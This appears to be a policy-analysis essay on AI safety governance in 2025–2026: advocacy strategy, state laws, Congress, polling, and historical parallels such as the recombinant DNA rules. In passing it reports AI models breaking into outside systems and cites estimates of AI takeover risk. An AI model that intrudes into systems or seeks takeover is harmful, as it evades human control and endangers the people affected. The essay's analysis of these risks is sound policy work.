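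Leicht thought that attention to AI would have grown without the campaigns, because medium-sized harms would probably come before catastrophic ones. The events of 2026 fit this view. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* relays a remark that "No one cared about AI until Mythos" and calls it fundamentally true. The remark is an exaggeration, given what happened in 2023, but it suggests that the awareness that advocates had raised earlier did not last well.

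Leicht preferred building institutions because governments can found safety institutes with little resistance, and because he expected the institutes' advice to carry weight at the next opportunity to make policy. Being founded early kept the American institute alive but did not give it that influence. When the opportunity came, Trump gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency.

Leicht admitted that the essay's case assumes danger grows fairly smoothly. If AI could jump from harmless to catastrophic, there might be no later chance to act on better evidence, and the essay would be less persuasive. Mythos was a sudden jump in one ability, and it served as a warning. The models that broke into outside systems that summer did no catastrophic damage either. Events so far fit the assumption of smooth growth but support it only weakly, because they would look the same if the dangerous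 jump were still to come.

### Working without government interest in 2025

By February 2025 Leicht thought the methods of 2023 were obsolete. Politicians now believed they understood AI, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Advocates therefore needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht found three kinds missing:

- **Voters.** People approve of safety rules when asked, but hardly anyone ranks them among their priorities.
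- **A party.** Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats strongly enough to punish it, while Democrats neither campaigned on it nor defended it much.
- **Quiet deals.** Congress passes many bills that few people notice, but only when they are politically cheap, and safety rules weren't.

Leicht warned against renaming safety "security" while making the same proposals, since officials would recognise the people and the requests. Leicht also advised against easy wins such as broad state bills, another California fight like the one over SB 1047, or alliances with opponents of data centres, because each would leave safety advocates held responsible for other people's bad laws.

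Leicht's warning about states looks like a mistake in hindsight. New York modeled its law on SB 53, and the drafters of the 2026 federal bills borrowed its duties. Leicht could fairly reply that SB 53 succeeded because it was unlike SB 1047. But a strategist who followed his advice and stayed out of California policy in 2025 would have missed the most productive American policy work of the year.

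The shortage of public support led to a longer disagreement over whether to build a popular movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that a movement would probably do more harm than good, because politicians would associate serious organisations with protesters they regarded as cranks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* took the opposite view in 2026, proposing to start from worries people already have, such as job losses and surveillance, and use them to introduce the risk of losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September provides some evidence. His warning reached a mass audience and Congress still passed nothing, so one such warning is not enough. It is still unknown whether years of organising would do better.

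In November 2025 Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, offered a more practical programme in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Whittlestone suggested that advocates work on three paths at once. They could try to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. They could take the current level of interest as given and look for measures that also serve other goals. And they could write policies for when interest rose.

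Whittlestone gave examples of measures with a second purpose. AI could speed up vaccine development, which helps against engineered pathogens and also appeals to a government that wants growth. A state that can monitor AI capabilities learns about foreign threats and promising technologies. Preparing for an AI-driven attack on infrastructure makes sense to officials who have no opinion about superintelligence. Whittlestone insisted that the second purpose be genuine, not a cover for safety policies.

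This advice has held up better than most. Whittlestone mentioned that "a stunning new capability" might revive interest within months, and Anthropic announced Mythos five months later. The June order dealt largely with defending infrastructure, which fits the example of a crisis. Preparation went less well, and by September there were several rival bills. Whittlestone had already noted that pursuing all three paths would take coordination among many organisations.

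### The forecast of January 2026

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) forecast that Congress would be deadlocked until the November midterms. Leicht expected a short window to open when the new Congress convened in January 2027 and to close when the presidential primary campaigns began, around the end of that year.

Democrats were forecast to cause the deadlock because they could expect better terms and more credit if they waited. Leicht thought Republicans' best hope of overriding state laws was to attach preemption to a child-safety bill, which few legislators would want to oppose in an election year. Republicans tried roughly that, and IAPP's *A view from DC* described negotiations over such a trade in June, with large gaps remaining between the parties. *Tech bull and bear cases AI framework*, an article on Democratic representative Ted Lieu's website, noted that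 Democrats' willingness to wait also gave Republicans a reason to make real concessions. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained some, and Trahan, a Democrat, didn't wait. But Congress passed no frontier law before the midterms, so the forecast was right about the outcome.

The forecast of deadlock was wrong about actions that didn't need a vote in Congress. Leicht's best guess was that "not much else will happen in policy until the midterms", apart from lawsuits over Trump's order on state AI laws. Five months later the government was arranging early access to models and using export controls to stop a release. The reasons for expecting deadlock all concerned Congress and didn't constrain the president. Anyone who spent the first half of 2026 preparing only for 2027 would have had little to offer the officials drafting the June order.

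It is too early to judge whether Leicht was right about the window. Leicht expected it to open because far fewer lawmakers would be content to do nothing about an issue voters cared about, and then to close because candidates gain from keeping an issue unresolved. Vice President Vance would have to defend the administration's record against Republicans more suspicious of technology companies, and Democrats would split between moderates and populists. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht later in 2026, described the public mood as very different from six months before, which fits the prediction that the window would open.

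Leicht's weakest assumption now is that Trump would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on. Leicht reasoned that vetoing a rare bipartisan law would embarrass Vance. Trump has since called the danger of extinction a hoax and settled for voluntary promises.

If the window does open, Leicht expects a bargain full of other groups' priorities, in which negotiators will drop any separate section on frontier safety as soon as it causes trouble. Leicht therefore advises building useful safety measures into popular legislation. A child-safety law, for example, could require tests for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) instead of age checks. Researchers already need those tests for frontier models.

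### Is political will the bottleneck?

In mid-2026 the director of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, argued that the field had plenty of ideas but too few people telling decision-makers about the problem. The argument starts from measures that nobody has adopted, such as mandatory gene-synthesis screening, which is cheap and has support from both American parties. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gives the best company 35 percent. A company that copied the best practices already used across the industry would get 59 percent.

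On this account, the obstacle is what officials believe. By the director's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches people across most tasks. Of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, about 7 percent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 percent explicitly described a threat to humanity's existence. The director blames advocates for part of this. Around ten organisations, most of which had backed a call for AI "red lines", named no specific risk in their joint draft submission to one international consultation because they feared officials would stop reading.

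Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. CeSIA's director would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. With the same total staff, equal numbers would require moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and three advocates for each researcher would require moving about 138.

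The director cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to show how much political will could reduce risk. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under "Plan D", where perhaps ten people in each company work on safety measures, and at about 7 percent under "Plan A", a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent, which means that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 58 percent rather than 84 percent.

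The revised gap of 26 percentage points is still very large, but it measures how much a plan would reduce the risk if adopted, not how much another advocate would raise the chance of adoption. If fifty new advocates raised that chance by one percentage point, they would cut the risk by 0.26 points. If they raised it by a hundredth of a point, they would cut the risk by 0.0026 points. The case for moving people into advocacy depends on how much they would raise that chance, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

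There is a little evidence that persuasion works. A study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable amount. The director concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent groups, but one could as easily conclude that persuasion takes a lot of effort. The better example is Canada, where a single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of legislators and prompted a series of parliamentary hearings. That is a lot for one person to achieve, though holding hearings is still far from passing a law.

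The director says that running a think tank that does this work is either a conflict of interest or two years of data, and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. That interest makes some of the director's admissions more persuasive. After Mythos, officials in the director's meetings took hacking more seriously, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether the model was just hype. CeSIA itself reacted too slowly to make much use of the moment.

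*AI 2040*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is the most detailed version of Plan A. It recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China verify each other's compliance and postpone superintelligence until 2040. In a late July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's estimate that something like this would happen was 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it did. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. That makes the plan more tractable, since its first step no longer needs a treaty.

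### Locking in bad rules, and making things worse

Ball thinks superintelligence is likely within twenty years but still opposes most early regulation because of path dependency, meaning that early choices are hard to reverse. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of open models. They might spread power that a few companies would otherwise hold, or they might prove a terrible idea, and a law written before anyone knows could lock in the wrong policy.

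For example, Ball doesn't want a law that assumes a particular way of giving models lasting memory. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends. Developers might let them read far more text at once, in which case existing safety rules would still roughly fit. Or they might build models that rewrite their own weights as they work, in which case a test before release would reveal much less because the model would keep changing.

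He makes exceptions where the threat is well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to think quantum computers will break current encryption, so governments were right to prepare replacements early. He puts much of biosecurity and cyber defence in the same category. He also changed his mind when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047. The model convinced him that capabilities would rise quickly, which is partly why he supported SB 53.

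The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that waiting for clarity could mean missing the deadline, and that early rules give officials time to learn from mistakes. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early law has a 60 percent chance of being well designed and removing a tenth of the risk, and a 40 percent chance of locking in harm as bad as two extra percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent expects to gain 3 points and lose 0.8. Someone who puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 0.3 and lose the same 0.8. The law is worth passing if the risk is above about 13 percent. Ball thinks a model turning on humanity is quite unlikely, and CeSIA's director doesn't, so they could disagree about whether to pass a bill even if they agreed about every detail of it.

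Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in Ball's position, as he quickly pointed out. The United States got a badly designed regime without passing any early law. Like other critics, Ball called the June order licensing in practice, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he added that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get approval. Officials who have no rules to apply when they get frightened will improvise some, and those rules can last too.

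Ball's proposals became more ambitious. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* quotes him as wanting a federal law on frontier development that overrides state law. According to SmarterX, he would have government-certified auditors check each company against its published safety framework, and officials would no longer clear models one at a time. This is close to what Illinois had just passed. It also avoids some of the lock-in he feared, because a company can revise its framework faster than Congress can amend a statute.

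Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a different worry, that people who campaign for a goal can bring about its opposite. He calls this pessimization. His main example from AI is the early effort to warn people about very powerful systems. The warnings came with few proposals for what to do, and some of the people who took them seriously founded companies to build such systems first. Those companies are now racing each other. An advocate who convinces a minister that AI will decide the fate of nations, but doesn't stay to help shape the response, might get a national AI programme instead of a safety law.

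*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* replies that the concept adds little and that ordinary mistakes explain most of the cases. That seems generally right, since running a campaign with no clear request is a familiar mistake. The history of the AI companies is still a serious warning, but it doesn't show how often advocacy backfires, because nobody knows how much later someone would have founded them without advocates' warnings. CeSIA's director responds that advocates now have specific requests ready, such as enforcing the EU code. This answers Ngo's objection fairly well for officials in Brussels, who have a law to enforce, but less well for a head of government who is mainly afraid of falling behind.

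### What the estimates imply for technical work

If governments do little, the people inside AI companies matter more. *Ten people on the inside*, written in January 2025, imagines a company that is careless about misaligned AI but employs about ten people who care and have a minimal budget. It argues that these ten could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful. Most people with the same concerns would be outside the company, so it recommends "exportable research", which the ten could use without much time or computing power.

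A weak government limits what advocates can achieve, but it also reduces the pressure on companies to adopt safety measures, leaving more for the ten researchers to do. That is a better reason to favour technical work in a bad political year than disappointment with policy. The researchers' influence is limited, though. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has said that doing about forty known things, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the risk of misalignment. He has also become much less hopeful that companies have the time or are willing to do them. If the main obstacle is that companies are unwilling, a regulator who can require these measures may help more than an eleventh researcher.

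The positions differ less about how many people should do technical work than about what those people should do.

| Position | What it implies for people with technical skills |
| --- | --- |
| Leicht, 2024 | Join or support public testing institutes |
| Whittlestone | Work on AI-aided defences and government monitoring, whatever the political mood |
| Leicht, January 2026 | Design tests that fit into popular bills by early 2027 |
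| CeSIA's director | Build demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and safety tools that any company can adopt |
| Ball | Put biological and cyber defence first, then help audit companies |
| *Ten people on the inside* | Take safety jobs at AI companies, or write research their staff can use |
| Kokotajlo | Build devices that let rival states verify each other's computing |

Rodriguez and Cox list hardware that could restrict existing data centres to running models, not training them, and auditing tools that protect trade secrets. Kokotajlo's suggestions are the most specific. He expects the first devices to cost a few billion dollars and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. For policy staff, he suggests smaller steps that don't depend on China, such as requiring companies to reserve 80 percent of their computing power for customers and only 20 percent for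 research. An engineer could start on the hardware even while no government was interested, and it would be worth much more if one became interested later.

Funders and career advisers have said less in public about changing their minds. Funders' grants suggest that they remained cautious about advocacy. The Center for AI Policy struggled to raise money even though few groups did similar work in Washington. CeSIA's director, who admired the center's strategy, doesn't know why it struggled. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving gave the clearest new advice from a funder, arguing that many people about to join research organisations, including policy ones such as GovAI, would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others.

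That advice makes choosing between policy and research less urgent, because trainees can decide later, when they know more about the next window. ML4Good, a series of training camps that CeSIA's director founded, has about 400 alumni. About 150 of them now work at places such as the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers.

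## Whether 2023 was an exception or a lasting change

Anyone who trains for AI policy work in 2026 will be looking for a job in 2027 or later, so the training is worth more if governments stay interested. Their interest rose suddenly in 2023, and there are now enough figures to judge roughly whether it has lasted.

### Three hypotheses

If 2023 was an anomaly, activity falls to roughly its pre-ChatGPT level. If it created a higher floor, activity drops from its peaks but stays well above the old level, without growing further. If it began a rising trend, activity still fluctuates, but later peaks and lows are both higher than earlier ones.

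Let *x* be the amount of activity in year *t*, *B* the level before 2023 and *F* the higher floor:

$$\text{anomaly: } x_t \to B \qquad \text{higher floor: } x_t \ge F > B \qquad \text{rising trend: } x_t = a + bt + s_t$$

In the rising trend, *b* is positive and the swings *s* cancel out over time.

The hypotheses imply different outcomes for 2025, the worst recent year for AI safety policy in Washington. If 2023 was an anomaly, 2025 should look like 2022, whereas a higher floor or a rising trend would put 2025 far above 2022. Distinguishing a floor from a trend requires comparing at least two low points, and there has been only one since 2023.

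If 2023 was an anomaly, new recruits should learn skills they can also use in technical research. If political interest in AI governance stays above its pre-2023 level, the field can keep about as many policy staff busy as it has now. If that interest keeps rising, the field should train more people than current jobs require.

### Bills and laws in the states

Organisations count state AI laws differently, so growth rates are meaningful only within a single series. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", which gives fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives 144 for 2025. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a New York University count of 159, with data-centre laws listed separately. Cato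 Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites a figure of about 100 from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

In the table below, the figures for state bills come from MultiState. The 2023 figure is a rough one from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The half-year figures come from NYU. The full-year figures for laws and both rows on Congress come from Stanford HAI, with the earlier years taken from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The frontier safety laws are those of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

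| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State AI bills introduced | – | Under 200 | 634 | 1,208 | – |
| State AI laws, full year | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| State AI laws, by 1 July | – | – | – | 121 | 109 |
| State frontier safety laws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI bills in Congress | About 75 | 171 | 221 | – | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |

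State activity on AI kept growing in 2025 while the federal government was removing requirements, which makes it hard to see 2023 as an exception. Bills are a weaker sign of lasting change than laws, because introducing one takes a legislator little effort. By MultiState's count, the share of bills that became law fell from 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025.

The lower half-year figure for 2026 may reflect the legislative calendar rather than a decline in lawmaking. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Stanford HAI's running totals imply that they passed 31 AI laws in 2025. If NYU counted about as many, the other states went from roughly 90 laws by July 2025 to 109 by July 2026, a rise of about a fifth. The number of states that had passed AI laws by 1 July also fell, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may be one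 reason, and the calendar explains four of the ten missing states.

Brennen found no clear sign that President Trump's December 2025 order, which threatened states' broadband money, determined which states passed AI laws. Without California, which had not yet passed an AI law that year, states with new laws had less broadband money on average than states without them. If California is counted as a state with a new law, the states with new laws had more on average.

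Most of these laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. Of the 144 laws from 2025 that MultiState counted, 67 restrict deepfakes, only 28 impose requirements on private companies, and two are frontier safety laws. In *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, the largest group of bills, 223, concerned governments' own use of AI. Companion chatbots were the most active subject in 2026, with 14 new laws by July. Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections from the frontier laws.

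A count of laws also can't show how strict they are. Stanford HAI's list of 2024 AI laws includes a Massachusetts act that spends $1.26 billion on information technology, of which $25 million is for AI. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law limits what governments may restrict. The count of AI-related federal regulations stayed high in 2025, at 58, even though Trump revoked the reporting duty that year. Even a duty to act may be unenforceable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a North Carolina framework that tells agencies to notify people affected by AI but states that it creates no enforceable right.

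The evidence for a lasting change is therefore much stronger for AI legislation in general than for frontier laws, which matter most to AI risk strategists. Three frontier laws in two years are too few to establish a trend. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that a technology trade association expects continued legislative activity in 2027. The forecast is plausible, but the association wants a single national approach, so it has a reason to stress the number of state bills.

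### Attention in Congress

The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose by 113 between 2022 and 2023, and about three quarters of that increase remained in 2025. But Congress heard from far fewer of the independent experts it had been so willing to listen to in 2023. If the 2023 witnesses came from each group in the same proportions as in the whole 2023–24 Congress, the number of academics fell from about 33 in 2023 to 15 in 2025, while the number from industry rose slightly, from about 35 to 38.

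The bill counts are harder to interpret because organisations count differently. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* found that members had introduced 145 AI bills in the current Congress by February 2026 and passed one, while Stanford HAI counted 392 for the previous two years. The apparent drop may partly reflect the difference in counting. In March 2024, for example, Chilson put the number of AI bills before Congress at 78, less than half of Stanford HAI's figure for 2023 alone.

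By mid-2026, CeSIA's director had counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), up from a handful in early 2023. The director also said the number was doubling about every five and a half months. Those statements don't fit together well. Growing from five members to 40 in 41 months takes three doublings, or one about every 14 months. The faster rate is possible only if the number stayed near five until early 2025. The count is also cumulative, so it rises whenever a new member mentions the subject, even if everyone else has stopped talking about it.

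Members of Congress who discuss AGI also don't necessarily worry about catastrophe. *What Washington Says About AGI* applied a stricter test and found that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. At least two of them, Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing the race to China. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that opinions on AI now largely follow party lines. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said that much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt".

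The range of proposals is much wider than in 2023, when licensing was the boldest idea at Sam Altman's Senate hearing. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, noted that neither Sanders's proposal nor the bills from Kennedy and Josh Hawley had a date for a vote. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before, but unlikely to do it quickly.

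### Safety institutes and political money

No government had an AI safety institute in 2022. By November 2024, the international network had ten members, though some had no separate institute yet. According to Stanford HAI, the network had over $11 million in research commitments.

Congress gave NIST's wider work on measuring AI at least $55 million for 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but kept the cap on the American institute's funding at $10 million, the same as in 2024. The survival of institutes on flat budgets fits a one-time, lasting increase in government support better than continuing growth.

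Political spending has grown much faster. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two former congressmen, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, responded with Public First, which planned to raise $50 million to support candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave that effort $20 million in February 2026. Meta also set up its own super PACs.

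Neither of the two main groups existed in 2023. Donors would have had little reason to commit $100 million against regulation they expected to fade by itself, so the money is some evidence that 2023 was not an exception. The money also makes strict laws harder to pass, and the side opposing them began with about twice as much as the side supporting them.

### What the polls measure

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they favour AI rules. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, cite a May 2025 survey of likely voters in which more than 70 percent wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. They also cite a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points.

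Some pollsters have a stake in the answer. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) relies on a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules. Concern outweighed excitement by 3 to 1, and respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about 10 to 1. The second comparison leaves out voluntary standards, which Trump chose.

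Public support for AI rules seems to fall when the rules would slow or block development. *AI Safety Briefing*, a campaign leaflet by Torres (2026), lists 2025 polls in which 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI should be subject to safety rules, 80 percent wanted rules even if they slowed development, and 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe. The first two figures are from Gallup and a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The last is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, so the drop may partly reflect differences between the polls.

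AP-NORC, a polling centre that doesn't campaign on AI, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. Its headline finding is good evidence of broad unease among American adults. But the finding doesn't measure concern about catastrophe, since respondents may have been thinking of jobs, schools or electricity bills.

Polls about particular dangers are more informative. In August 2024, Pew found that 66 percent of American adults were highly concerned about AI and misinformation, and 56 percent about job losses. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43 percent were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The pollsters and questions differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but 43 percent is far more than a fringe. YouGov also found that the share of people expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025.

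AI's salience, meaning how high people rank it as an issue without being prompted, was very low. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1 percent mentioned AI. Pew's list of 24 national problems that February didn't include AI, so it doesn't show how concerned people were about it. A commenter on Herd's post cites a later poll in which 51 percent of voters either didn't care which party was better on AI or saw no difference, compared with around 20 percent for issues like immigration and crime.

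Herd replied that opinion can shift very quickly, as it did just before the Covid lockdowns. Herd added that candidates would change what they say if AI became as important to voters as immigration, which 7 percent of voters in the commenter's poll ranked first. Sanders and Schneier also expected AI to matter more to voters and pointed to local opposition to data centres. They were probably right about data centres, since states passed 28 laws on them in the first half of 2026. But public concern about data centres doesn't necessarily help with catastrophic risk. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

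### The best case for an anomaly

The conditions that made AI governance easy in 2023 have mostly disappeared. Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, were unusually receptive. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Schumer arranged three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums with AI experts, and that Congress then paid little attention until Mythos. In 2023, opponents had no large super PAC, AI was new to most politicians, and the parties had not yet taken sides. No later summit text has combined a warning about catastrophe as strong as Bletchley's with both American and Chinese support, and no federal reporting requirement has replaced Biden's.

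But governments acted again in 2026 without those advantages. Trump was hostile to regulation, the parties disagreed, and opponents had over $100 million. The administration still stopped the release of two models, and Illinois added outside audits to its frontier law. The lack of organised opposition in 2023 was also mostly limited to the United States. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that year between senior European Commission officials and outside groups, 84 of them with industry. The EU adopted its rules for frontier models anyway.

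The bursts of attention in 2023 and 2026 both followed sudden improvements in what AI models could do. That makes the argument that 2026 was just a second exception, caused by Mythos, less convincing. AI models are still improving rapidly, and as long as that continues, more such bursts are likely, though nobody can say when.

On this evidence, the chance that 2023 was an anomaly is perhaps one in ten for AI policy in general. It is higher for policy on catastrophic risk, perhaps one in four, because only three state laws address that risk and Congress could still override them. Policy activity seems somewhat more likely to keep rising than to level off above where it was before 2023. This judgment rests mainly on the continued improvement of AI, because the policy figures alone don't settle the question.

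### What to watch in 2027

The thresholds below are rough judgements, and each row needs the same counting method as before.

| Observation in 2027 | Anomaly | Higher floor | Rising trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State AI laws, by Stanford HAI's method | Under 50 | 120 to 180 | Over 200 |
| State frontier safety laws | Repeals, or a federal law that replaces them with nothing | One new law at most | Several, some in Republican-led states |
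| Members of Congress who have discussed AGI or loss of control, by mid-2027 | About 40 | About 50 | 70 or more |
| Funding for the US testing centre | Sharp cuts or closure | About $10 million | $20 million or more |
| Americans who name AI unprompted as the top problem | Close to none | 1 or 2 percent | 5 percent or more |

State laws should be the fairest test, because the legislatures of Texas and the three other states that did not meet in 2026 will meet in 2027, making that year directly comparable with 2025. The figure of 50 members of Congress is based on about ten more members raising the subject each year, the average since early 2023. If the number really doubles every five and a half months, it will reach about 180 by mid-2027. Counting witnesses will be less useful, because Democrats won both chambers in November and new committee leaders will probably hold more AI hearings anyway.

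Another event like Mythos would make these results harder to interpret, since a burst of activity after something frightening is possible under any of the hypotheses. The most informative outcome would be legislators continuing to work on frontier safety through several months without such an event, because nobody has yet seen whether they would.

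## Regulatory swings in earlier technologies

American policy on frontier AI tightened in 2023, loosened in 2025 and partly tightened again in 2026. Several older technologies went through similar reversals, and in most cases we now know how the dispute ended.

### What follows a first burst of rules

In a regulatory pendulum, rules tighten and loosen in turn as power, events or opinion change. On this view, an initial burst of rules leads to a repeal, which then leads to new rules. *Regulatory Oscillation*, a law-journal essay from Joe Biden's presidency, argues that federal regulation mostly advanced for 28 years after the Reagan era. Then Donald Trump reversed many of Barack Obama's environmental rules, and Biden set out to restore them. The essay predicted that rules would "blink into and out of existence" every four, eight or twelve years.

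In a regulatory ratchet, rules only accumulate, because each one creates demand for others and few people have a reason to remove old ones. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee 2019) applies this idea to American health care, and *The Consequences of Regulatory Accumulation*, from the Mercatus Center, discusses the obstacles that defeated earlier efforts to remove rules. Federal AI policy has not been a strict ratchet, since Biden's reporting duty ended, but the states' frontier safety laws have only accumulated so far.

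A 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, describes five stages of public attention to a problem. At first only specialists worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident of a quick solution. In the third stage people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. In the fourth, interest declines, often because a newer problem has reached its second stage, and in the fifth the old problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention". But agencies founded during the excitement "almost always persist", though usually underfunded, and the problem gets more attention on average than it did before the cycle began.

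This fits the US AI Safety Institute fairly well. It fits public attention to AI less well, because Downs thought the problems that fade are those that are not exciting, or no longer exciting, and each new generation of models makes AI exciting again.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea on 2,071 cases in which the US government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, such as defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which they left out of the five, doesn't fit this pattern. After peaking in the 1940s, it averaged about 16 changes a decade, the same number as in the seven years of data before the peak. Because the measure counts abolitions as activity, it can show that governments stayed busy with a subject but not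 whether they tightened or loosened the rules.

In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a fourth pattern, punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of small adjustments alternate with short bursts of large change. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) attribute this pattern to limited attention. Specialists handle most subjects out of public view, and Congress and the president can deal with only a few at a time. When a subject reaches them, newcomers join in and may rewrite the rules. In the late 1960s, for example, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

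The theory predicts that after a burst, new institutions will hold policy near its new level until the next burst, while the pendulum view predicts that policy will swing back. The four cases below include examples of both outcomes.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

In 1973 biologists began to worry that joining DNA from different organisms might accidentally produce a dangerous microbe. Although nobody had been hurt, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause with containment rules matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

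The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The strictest level required airlocks and protective clothing. According to a congressional research brief, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. A scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants for treating two patients with recombinant DNA without permission in 1980.

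Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Some would have paused the research pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed laboratories. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines because officials could revise them easily. Scientists also lobbied Congress. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 magazine article hostile to regulation, reported that 137 of them had signed a letter opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill.

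The NIH relaxed the guidelines as experiments went on without causing harm. It eased them at the start of 1979 and twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used. Some of the scientists who had called for caution at Asilomar now wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

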